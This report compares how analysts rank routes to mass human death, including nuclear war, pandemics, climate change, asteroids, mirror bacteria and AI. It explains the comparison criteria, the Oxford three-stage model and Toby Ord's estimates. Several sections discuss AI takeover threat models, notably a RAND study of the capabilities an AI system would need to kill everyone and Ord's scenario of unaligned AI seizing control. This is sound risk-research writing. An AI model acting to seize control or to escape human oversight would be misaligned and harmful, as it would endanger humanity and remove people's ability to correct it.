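# Criteria for comparing physical routes to mass human death, and why published rankings disagree

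## What is compared, and the six criteria

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk try to work out which events that could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, deserve the most attention. They usually compare nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), extreme global warming, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. Governments can use such comparisons to divide money and effort between prevention, warning and recovery. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of this kind.

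Published comparisons rank these hazards differently. RAND, an American research institute, carried out the assessment that the 2022 Act called for. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report, states that nuclear war could kill billions of people and that the ecological damage could result in human extinction. Its summary of the worst consequences of a pandemic lists death, illness and social disruption, but not extinction. A year later, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, described a separate study with nearly the opposite result. His team thought that a pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, and that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors even if it used every warhead in existence.

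Part of the gap comes from wording, since "could result in extinction" and "would most likely fall short of it" can both be true. More of it comes from the two teams asking different questions. Willis and colleagues surveyed hazards of every origin, including natural ones. Vermeer's team imagined an AI system that sets out to kill everyone, and assessed how close each hazard would bring it to that goal.

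### Routes and endpoints

In this report, a route is a broad class of physical hazard that could kill very many people. Nuclear war is one route, whether it begins with a false alarm or grows out of a conventional war. A single rank for a route therefore averages over scenarios that may have little in common.

Artificial intelligence fits the scheme badly because machines under AI control could be a route of their own, but an AI system could also set off one of the other routes, as in Vermeer's study. Willis and colleagues treat AI as both, saying that it amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and could also destabilise societies directly. An analyst who counts an AI-assisted pandemic under "AI" will get a different ranking from one who counts it under "pandemics", even if the two agree on every fact.

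The endpoint is the outcome whose likelihood or feasibility the analyst wants to know. Four are in common use.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but authors disagree on how large. *Global Existential Risks*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, quotes the 2022 Act, which refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale but gives no number. Other authors set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed between 1 and 6 per cent of people then alive, would not meet that threshold.

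Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys count a fall to a few thousand survivors as well.

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and lasting subjugation. They use "existential risk" for the risk of any of these. Congress defined that term more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (US Code, GovInfo).

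Takeover, the last of the four, is the loss of effective human control over the world to AI systems, whether or not anyone dies. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, lists "an irreversible loss of human control" as a separate danger alongside large-scale social harms and malicious use. Takeover could happen before mass death or without it, so it is hard to place on a scale of casualties.

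How much the choice of endpoint matters is easiest to see in a calculation that Vermeer gives in Scientific American. Suppose a hazard kills 99.99 per cent of everyone. One person in ten thousand survives, and with a world population of about 8 billion that leaves

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 people.

Vermeer estimates that reviving the species would take a few thousand people. To reduce the population to 5,000, a hazard would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of humanity. Nearly everything that makes a hazard terrible to live through would happen long before that point, without counting as extinction under the strict definition.

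The "few thousand" figure has some support from conservation biology. According to The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth*, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's criteria imply a total of 250 to 500 people to avoid inbreeding, and 2,500 to 5,000 to keep enough genetic variety for later adaptation. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* describes a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies across species, which put the minimum viable population at more than a few thousand individuals. A possible human precedent comes from a genetic study covered in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*, which proposes that the ancestors of modern humans once dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals. That figure excludes people who were not breeding. If the conservation criteria's ratio of five to ten people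 per effective breeder held then, the whole population was around 6,000 to 13,000.

These thresholds are genetic minimums and don't account for whether survivors could feed themselves or find one another. If 800,000 people survived in a thousand isolated groups of 800, each group would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't establish that the species would survive. It does imply that a hazard can rank very near the top by expected deaths but low by chance of extinction.

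### Six questions about a hazard

Analysts rarely use an identical set of criteria, but most of what they ask falls under six headings.

| Criterion | The question | Usual form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required capability and resources | What must be in someone's hands before the hazard can begin? | Number of people, skill, cost, control of physical systems |
| Self-replication and scalability | Does the harm grow by itself, or does each increase take new effort? | Growth rate, or the harm that follows from one decision |
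| Speed | How long is it from the start to the worst of the harm? | A duration, from minutes to centuries |
| Detectability before effect | Would anyone notice before people begin to die? | Length of warning, or a chance of detection |
| Dependence on human cooperation | How many people must help, or at least not refuse? | A head count, and whether the helpers know what they are part of |
| Reversibility | Can people halt the process, or recover afterwards? | Time to recovery, or a chance that the loss is permanent |

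The fullest source for most of these criteria is *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper by three Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg. They divide an extinction event into stages and consider what might stop it at each. For required capability, they separate hazards that a few people can trigger from those that need very many, with a blurry boundary somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people. They think that few plausible risks lie near this boundary, and that most need either a small, cohesive group, such as a company or a military unit, or something like the population of a major power. This criterion doesn't apply to natural hazards such as asteroids, which need no one's resources, so analysts use frequency instead. Willis and colleagues estimate that impacts large enough for global devastation occur about once every ten million years.

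Self-replication and scalability belong together because both describe how something small can cause great harm. An epidemic grows as the pathogen replicates and spreads. Nuclear war can scale without self-replication because people built a system that concentrates power, so a few decisions within a chain of command can cause enormous destruction.

On speed, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that whether a hazard counts as fast depends on how quickly institutions can react, so the same hazard may become "slower" as response improves. They add that very slow hazards are also dangerous, since people may be bad at dealing with harm that will not appear for generations.

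Their examples for detectability are asbestos, which came into wide use before anyone realised that it made people ill, and fossil fuels, which people burned on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. In both cases the activity was in plain view, but people did not see the damage it was doing.

Dependence on human cooperation overlaps with required capability, but it concerns who could refuse to help rather than what someone must have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that people tend to avoid and discourage processes that harm them. A process that does great damage must therefore need little help from people or get around their reluctance in some other way, for instance because they do not know about the harm or cannot coordinate to stop it.

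Reversibility covers both whether people can stop or undo the hazard itself and whether a society that has been through it can rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the chance that a collapsed civilisation would never recover as an open and important question. Much of the disagreement about existential catastrophe, as opposed to extinction, depends on that chance.

### How the criteria interact

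Speed and detectability mean little separately. Defence depends on the response window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the point after which action no longer prevents the outcome. A large asteroid does its damage almost at once, but astronomers might detect it years ahead. Climate change is slow, but much of the time available to respond passed before anyone took it seriously.

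For a hazard that grows exponentially the window has a simple form. Let D be its size when it first becomes detectable, L the size beyond which no response can prevent the outcome, and T the time it takes to double. Then

response window = T × log₂(L / D).

A hypothetical hazard doubles every week, becomes detectable at 1,000 cases and can no longer be stopped at about a million. The window for stopping it is ten doublings, or ten weeks. Better monitoring that detects it at 500 cases adds one week. Measures that slow the spread, so that each doubling takes two weeks, add ten. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend earlier detection, slower propagation and a shorter lag between detection and response. Every day that officials spend noticing, deciding and organising shortens the window, and if the lag is longer than the window, the warning is of no use.

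L also depends on the endpoint. The last chance to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity comes earlier than the last chance to prevent extinction, so the same hazard can leave enough time to prevent extinction but too little to prevent a global catastrophe.

The need for cooperation also affects detectability. If a harmful project needs many knowing helpers, any of them might object, talk or make a mistake. Suppose that each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the project away. The chance that it stays hidden is about 90 per cent with ten helpers, about 37 per cent with a hundred, and close to nil with a thousand. The true decline is probably less steep, because members of a closed group share beliefs and watch one another, so their chances are not independent. Needing many helpers gives no protection if they do not know what they are contributing to, cannot refuse, or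 know and carry on regardless. Hundreds of millions of people take part in heating the climate, for example, and their number has made the problem harder to solve.

### Gates, scores and the likelihood of an attempt

Analysts commonly combine the answers to the six questions in two ways. They can treat a criterion as a gate, which a route must meet to count at all, however well it scores on the others. They can also use a weighted score, which adds up marks on several criteria, so that a high mark on one can make up for a low mark on another.

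Vermeer and his team identified four capabilities that an AI system would need to cause extinction, including control over key physical systems and the ability to keep operating without human support. They concluded that an attempt lacking any one of them would fail, so speed cannot make up for a missing capability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' method is closer to this than to a scoring system, because they multiply probabilities instead of adding marks, and one probability near zero brings the whole product near zero.

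Gates suit extinction because some conditions are necessary for it. A hazard that cannot reach everyone does not cause extinction, however fast it is. But gates turn an uncertain judgement into a yes or a no. If an analyst sets a gate slightly too high, a route drops off the list, and the final ranking doesn't show how close the call was. Weighted scores keep every route in view and make more sense for general preparedness, where a hazard that is fairly bad in five respects may deserve more money than one that is extreme in one. But a score can put a route near the top that could never produce the endpoint in question. Scores also tend to count things twice because the criteria are related. A hazard that gets high marks for both speed and poor detectability may be getting them for the same underlying fact, a short response window. A later section uses worked numbers to show how far the choice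 of weights can reorder a list.

The last distinction is between the probability that a hazard begins and the probability that, once begun, it runs through to the endpoint. The probability of the outcome is the product of the two. For deliberate harm, the first is the probability that someone tries, and the second is the probability that the attempt succeeds. For accidents and natural hazards, the first is just the chance that the event occurs.

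Some assessments answer only the second question. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. He was sceptical that forecasts of the combined probability, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent for AI-caused extinction by 2100, are of much use for policy. His doubt is partly justified, because the first factor is often the one that nobody can estimate precisely. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century that run from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and better modelling of the effects of such a war would not narrow that range. But if the first factor is left out, a route that would almost certainly succeed but that nobody will ever attempt ranks above one that would succeed one time in a hundred and that several governments could already set off.

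## The Oxford three-stage model: starting, spreading and reaching everyone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide a hazard's path to human extinction into three stages, in which it starts causing damage, grows to a global scale, and reaches everyone. They observe that new kinds of harm appear all the time, but the large majority pose essentially no risk of extinction. They argue that this is because humanity has a layer of defence at each stage, and each layer stops most hazards.

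Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, and much of it comes from how people already live. They are spread widely over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years of food stored.

### The classes of hazard

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort hazards by how people could stop them, and give each hazard one class per stage. Other researchers have sorted hazards by what they damage. Shahar Avin and colleagues, for example, listed 45 critical systems in a 2018 classification. A natural and an engineered pandemic may spread in the same way and damage the same systems, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put them in different classes because different policies would prevent them.

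| Stage and defence | Class | What puts a hazard in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (prevention) | Natural | It starts outside human control |
| | Unseen | A few people trigger it, unaware that it could do harm |
| | Accident | A few people trigger it unintentionally, though the danger was known |
| | Malicious | A few people want to do widespread damage |
| | Latent | Many people contribute without knowing about the damage |
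| | Commons | Many people know about the damage but fail to coordinate |
| | Conflict | Many people harm others deliberately, as in war |
| Scaling (response) | Large | The damage is already vast when anyone can first react |
| | Leverage | One step, or a very few, multiplies the damage enormously |
| | Cascading | The damage grows through many moderate steps |
| Endgame (resilience) | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be |
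| | Vector | People carry it with them |
| | Agency | Someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone |
| | Habitat | The environment can no longer easily support human life |
| | Capability | Society permanently loses an ability that it needs in the long run |

The scheme is most useful for splitting up routes that usually get a single rank. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two nuclear wars. In one, a false alarm leads a government to launch its weapons, and humanity dies out in the nuclear winter that follows, a long cooling that ruins harvests. They class this as accident, leverage and habitat. In the other, a conventional war escalates. Some people live through it, but civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided finishes off the survivors. That war is conflict, leverage and capability. More reliable warning systems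 would help against the false alarm and do little about the escalating war. Stored food might save people from the nuclear winter but wouldn't by itself rebuild a civilisation. (How likely survivors are to rebuild is the question on which the philosopher Toby Ord's ranking turns.)

The three researchers admit that some of the boundaries are soft. They put climate change under both "latent" and "commons", depending on how well people understand it. A hazard can also change class as knowledge improves. In 2020 they called the scenario of an AI system that wipes out humanity "unseen", reasoning that nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave that way. Developers have since heard many warnings, so "accident" would now be the better label for an AI catastrophe that nobody intended. The change matters for policy because people can design safeguards against an accident they have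 foreseen, whereas the main defence against an unseen hazard is to look for it.

### The formula

The model becomes quantitative with three probabilities over a fixed period, say until 2100. Let c be the chance that a hazard causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction from that hazard is

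p = c × g × e.

Take a hypothetical hazard with c = 0.1, g = 0.1 and e = 0.01. Then

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. The chance of a global catastrophe is c × g = 0.01, a hundred times higher, so 99 out of 100 such catastrophes would leave survivors who could carry on the species.

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, to 0.00005. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding where to spend money should compare relative changes and ask which number they can halve the most times. Absolute changes mislead because their effect depends on how large the number was to begin with. Lowering c from 0.1 to 0.09 reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth, while lowering e by the same 0.01 would eliminate it.

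A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, and it is unclear whether anyone could lower g much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and on securing food production, which lowers e. When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a hazard, they recommend spending on all of them, because the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out. A small budget may run out first, so this advice applies mainly to large budgets.

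The formula is much more exact than the numbers that go into it. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. The result of one in ten thousand could then be anywhere from about one in 270,000 to one in 370, a range wide enough to reverse many rankings. The halving rule is less sensitive to these errors because it depends on how an intervention changes a probability, not on the probability's exact value.

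### When the stages share causes

Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if g and e are conditional, meaning that g is the chance of global spread given that the catastrophe has already begun. Estimating each stage separately and using an average for each fails when one cause weakens several defences at once.

Suppose that the world is calm with a probability of 0.9, and that c, g and e are then 0.05, 0.05 and 0.005. With a probability of 0.1 a war between great powers has wrecked international cooperation, and each of the three is eleven times as high: 0.55, 0.55 and 0.055. An analyst who averages each stage separately gets 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the same figures as before, and again arrives at 0.0001. The correct calculation multiplies the stages within each world and only then averages:

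0.9 × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.005) + 0.1 × (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.055) ≈ 0.0017.

The risk is about 17 times higher than the analyst thought, and more than 99 per cent of it comes from the world at war. The formula still holds, but the analyst's values for g and e were wrong. Once a catastrophe has begun, the chance that the world is at war rises from 10 to 55 per cent, so g should have been 0.325. By the same reasoning, e should have been about 0.05.

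Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they left interactions between the layers out of their calculation. They do discuss shared causes in words, as "risk factors", which are events or conditions that weaken the defences without threatening extinction themselves. Their examples include regional wars that hinder cooperation, and growing specialisation and interdependence. A global catastrophe can also be a risk factor, since two in quick succession might cause extinction when neither could alone. As a small-scale precedent, they cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing aircraft on a separate route from those taking off.

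In the worked example, halving the chance of a great-power war reduces the risk of extinction from 0.0017 to about 0.0008. Halving c, g or e would reduce the risk from this one hazard by as much, but preventing war would also reduce the risk from every other hazard that war makes worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether money does more good against risk factors or against particular hazards.

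Dependence between stages can also lower the risk. A frightening start might make governments more careful than usual, and a separate estimate of g would then be too high. A single measure can also lower the risk at one stage and raise it at another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow its spread, but they might also delay research on a treatment that would stop the disease from being fatal.

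### Hazards that multiply by themselves

How far a hazard can scale depends largely on who or what spreads it. In a conventional war, an army needs roughly twice the soldiers, weapons and time to do twice the damage. If one unit of effort reaches a thousand people, reaching 8 billion takes 8 million units. Someone must supply every unit, and can run short, meet resistance or refuse.

A hazard that replicates needs outside effort only at the start. In theory, one case that doubles at every step passes 8 billion after 33 steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that cascading hazards normally grow without human decisions to further them, and name escalating conflict as the major exception. Analysts give self-replication so much weight because it removes the link between the size of the cause and the size of the harm, and with it much of the protection that comes from needing many people's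 help.

Leverage, as in nuclear war, also breaks that link, but people have built the means of large-scale harm beforehand, and the damage does not replicate itself. Leverage hazards offer few chances to intervene, and stopping even one step can prevent most of the harm. Cascading hazards usually offer many chances, and earlier interventions achieve more.

When something multiplies, a small change in its growth rate makes a large difference to the total. One case becomes about a million after twenty steps of doubling, but only about 3,300 if each step multiplies the number by 1.5. Reducing the growth factor by a quarter therefore reduces the harm by more than 99 per cent, whereas a quarter less effort in the conventional war would have reduced the damage by about a quarter.

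The doubling calculation becomes badly misleading towards the end, because growth slows long before everyone is reached. Going from a tenth of humanity to all of it takes only 3.3 more doublings, which makes the step from global catastrophe to extinction look like the shortest part of the process. But an epidemic runs short of people to infect. If each case would cause two others in a fully susceptible population, new cases start to fall once half the population has had the disease. In the simplest textbook model, the epidemic then dies out with about a fifth of the population never infected, even if nobody tries to stop it.

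If people respond by halving their contacts, each case in this example causes one other instead of two, and the epidemic stops growing. Treatments, vaccines and organised quarantine take longer, but slower growth leaves more time for them to arrive. The response can fail if people do not recognise the danger or do not trust one another enough to cooperate. The hazard may also disable the response. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing plans for a power cut only on computers.

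Isolated groups are the last obstacle to a vector hazard. It spreads where people carry it, so to cause extinction directly it would have to reach remote peoples, submarine crews and people in shelters. Researchers disagree about whether to build more refuges. Karim Jebari has proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground ones with permanent staff. Nick Beckstead has argued that they would add little, because remote peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the protection. His argument is also a reason to think that e is low for many pandemics. RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction had to account for isolated communities too.

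A high score for spreading therefore doesn't imply a high score for reaching everyone. Compare two hypothetical hazards that are equally likely to start, with c = 0.1:

| | g | e | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads easily, misses isolated groups | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Rarely becomes global, but then is hard to escape | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

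The hazard that spreads easily is ten times as likely as the other to cause a global catastrophe but half as likely to cause extinction. A ranking that used self-replication as a general sign of severity would put it first for both outcomes, which would be wrong for extinction.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Isolation works best against a hazard that eventually dies out. It would give much less protection against something that established itself permanently in the environment, as mirror bacteria might. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, and nobody has made one. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating them (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They thought the capability was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances.

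Mirror bacteria would rank near the bottom of any list based on required capability alone. Adamala and colleagues gave more weight to self-spread and irreversibility. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in humans and in a large share of other animal and plant species, and they thought even a more limited spread could do irreversible harm. Countermeasures might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them everywhere. Most of the group had been sceptical of these risks at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves in the long term.

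The three-stage model makes this order of priorities easier to understand, although the *Science* paper does not use it. If the organism could become permanent and global, g and e may both be high and hard to reduce. At present c is practically zero and depends on the choices of a small number of laboratories and funders, so prevention is the most effective use of effort. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. The risk is negligible over the next five years, but an estimate that runs to 2100 has to include several decades in which someone might be able to build the organism. Two of the signatories give a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health.

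*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), warns that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment and defence become impossible. If so, there would be no time to respond. Governments that adapt their rules as a danger develops would have few reliable warning signs, and governments that wait for harm would be too late. The report therefore concentrates on prevention and treats countermeasures and resilience as limited contingencies. This departs from the usual advice to spend heavily on all three layers, but it fits the halving rule behind that advice.

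The risk of irreversible harm would count for less if mirror bacteria had great benefits. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition, since chemists could make the useful mirror molecules without the organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Because society would give up little by stopping work on mirror bacteria, the case is a weak precedent for banning other technologies over an uncertain but irreversible harm. Most of those technologies have benefits that someone would have to forgo.

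Adamala and colleagues recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders to say publicly that they will not support it. They also wanted some of the enabling technologies to be governed, with regular reviews as the science advances. They did not accept built-in safeguards as a reason to go ahead, because laboratory accidents happen and other groups could repeat the work without them. They asked for no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for medicine and other uses, and they invited evidence that would prove them wrong.

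### Objections, and the position in 2025 and 2026

Critics have questioned the strength of the evidence and the breadth of the response. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so every claim about its behaviour is an inference from known biology. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, says it is too strong to claim that such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life. It reports that British scientific advisers thought the reversed structure might hinder the organism in some respects as well as help it. These doubts are a good reason to treat g and e as uncertain, but a weaker reason to build the organism and find out, because an experiment that settled the question could also cause the harm. Adamala and colleagues suggest safer research that would reduce some of the uncertainty without building mirror bacteria.

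A 2026 panel in Geneva raised several other doubts. According to *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account by GESDA, the foundation that organised it, public concern has concentrated on an organism that may never exist, while current research includes molecules with promising uses. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation, argued for clear and narrow red lines instead of broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. His position is closer to that of the *Science* paper than it may sound, because the paper would also leave most research on mirror molecules alone. The harder disagreement is over how early in the research leading to the organism the line should be drawn. An earlier line gives more protection if someone ignores it, but it also restricts more useful work.

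Another panellist, Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind, favoured "adaptive governance", oversight that changes as quickly as the technology does. That is sensible for most technologies, but Kalra and colleagues reject it here because it relies on seeing early signs of trouble and correcting course. Whether they are right depends on how irreversible the harm would be, which nobody can test directly.

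According to GESDA, mainstream public funders supported the early research, while the recent campaign about the risks has links to philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. Those links may well explain why the subject gets attention ahead of other dangers. They are a weaker reason to doubt the warning, because several of its authors were arguing against their own research plans. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article, notes that the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US grant for mirror cell research.

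International bodies have mostly supported the warning. The Spirit of Asilomar, a statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference, opposed creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international frameworks, according to the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*.

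Governments have been slower to make binding rules. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that governments had not yet set out policy responses by the end of July 2026. The Biologist quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. It adds that UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has only listed mirror biology in its guidance on research open to misuse. Mint, however, describes a moratorium that has held. The two accounts are compatible if researchers have stopped voluntarily and no government has required them to.

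Voluntary restraint of that kind may not last. Mint attributes the restraint to five conditions: researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, there was no commercial money in the dangerous capability, the field was small, no state had staked its competitive position on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their work. The condition about states worries Kalra and colleagues most. They recommend that the United States engage China early and openly, and commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying.

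## Toby Ord's ranking: whether humanity could recover

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria gave particular weight to irreversible harm. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had already based a ranking on irreversibility in *The Precipice* (2020). For each hazard, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, within the next hundred years.

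| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Range if he is wrong by a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 1 in 3 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused hazards | 1 in 30 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 |
| Other human-caused hazards | 1 in 50 | 1 in 150 to 1 in 17 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 330 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 330 |
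| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 330 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3 million to 1 in 330,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 3 billion to 1 in 330 million |

Ord puts the total at about 1 in 6. The last column shows the range for each hazard based on his warning that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Errors of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, but they could not put nuclear war above either. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post, questions whether anyone can know even the order of magnitude for most of these hazards. If errors of a factor of ten are possible, engineered pandemics could be as low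 as 1 in 300 and nuclear war as high as 1 in 100.

### How Ord reached the numbers

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* when the book came out. He said the figures were his subjective estimates and that the evidence in the book would not force a reader to accept them. He published them because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

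For nuclear war he multiplies a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Ord had expected a higher figure when he began the book. He lowered it partly because the scientists who now study nuclear winter say, when asked, that they don't see how it could cause extinction, though Carl Sagan, an earlier researcher, thought it could. Most of the remaining 2 per cent comes from possibilities that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so other effects may still be undiscovered. A future arms race could also produce much larger arsenals.

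For AI he multiplies a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of the future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

The 50 per cent agrees with surveys of AI experts and of the public. The 20 per cent has less support, since neither of Ord's two arguments for it yields a number. The first is that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own destiny because of their cognitive abilities, and a more intelligent system would remove this advantage. The second is that the researchers who try to align AI systems with human values find the work extremely difficult. Ord accepted that someone might reasonably put the whole risk at 2 per cent instead of 10, and thought that the right course of action would be much the same. At 2 per cent, however, AI would rank below engineered pandemics.

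It is also unclear which scenarios Ord's AI figure covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes systems that pursue their own goals from systems that faithfully serve a power-hungry owner, among other cases. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control but mentions the others as threats, and the post's author could not tell which of them he had counted.

In the interview Ord gives no such product for engineered pandemics. He starts from natural ones, which he rates low because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving so long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Engineered pandemics have no such record. More importantly for Ord, a person might deliberately try to kill everyone, which natural selection does not do. He told the interviewers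 that he had held back "quite a lot" about the worst cases, to avoid helping anyone cause them. That is sensible, but it means readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind one of his largest figures.

All the estimates in the table are of the risk that Ord thinks will remain after people respond substantially to the dangers. He expects near misses and visible technical progress to prompt action, especially on AI and engineered pandemics. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring the dangers, his total would rise to 1 in 3.

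In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said whether the main risks had risen or fallen. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved far. He thought climate risk had fallen, since emissions were no longer heading for the worst standard scenario and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. In the talk's forum discussion, a commenter, apparently Ord, later conceded that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction.

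He called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. Vaccine development had become much faster, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Government interest in AI safety had grown, but so had the race between large companies. Ord was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals), though he expected people to build agents out of them. Developers have since done so, which weakens that reassurance.

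### Permanence instead of deaths

Deaths affect Ord's ranking only indirectly. A disaster that killed most of humanity would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but an irreversible takeover by AI systems would, even if it killed few people.

In 2022 Xia and colleagues modelled the effects of nuclear war on climate and food, and estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. If a full-scale war would kill 5 billion, Ord's 5 per cent chance of one implies 250 million expected deaths over the century. A hypothetical takeover that kills one million people and leaves everyone else permanently powerless, given Ord's 10 per cent chance, implies 100,000 expected deaths. The war is 2,500 times worse than the takeover by expected deaths, but the takeover is 100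 times worse by Ord's measure.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential or, in the terms used earlier, when the response window closes. That moment may come long before most of the deaths. For an asteroid, it could be the last day when people could have launched a mission to deflect it or started storing enough food. For climate change, it could come centuries before the worst effects.

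Ord's endpoint also requires a value judgement, unlike a death toll. An analyst needs some idea of what humanity ought to achieve before calling a future a dystopia or a loss of potential. People disagree about that, so two analysts could expect the same future but differ over whether it belongs in the table.

### Stopping, undoing and rebuilding

Reversibility combines the ability to stop a hazard, undo its damage and rebuild afterwards. A route can do well on one of these and badly on another.

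| Route | Stopping it once begun | Undoing the damage | Rebuilding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Leaders can stop launching, but nobody can recall smoke from the upper atmosphere | The smoke clears over some years | Plausible from regions that escape the worst |
| Pandemic | Often possible, through fewer contacts and through vaccines | Outbreaks end, but lost people and skills do not return | Buildings, machines and farmland survive |
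| Extreme heating | People can cut emissions, but feedbacks may add further warming | Very slow, over centuries or longer | Depends on where people can still grow food |
| AI takeover | Hard if the systems resist | Requires people to regain control | Many people may survive without the freedom to rebuild |

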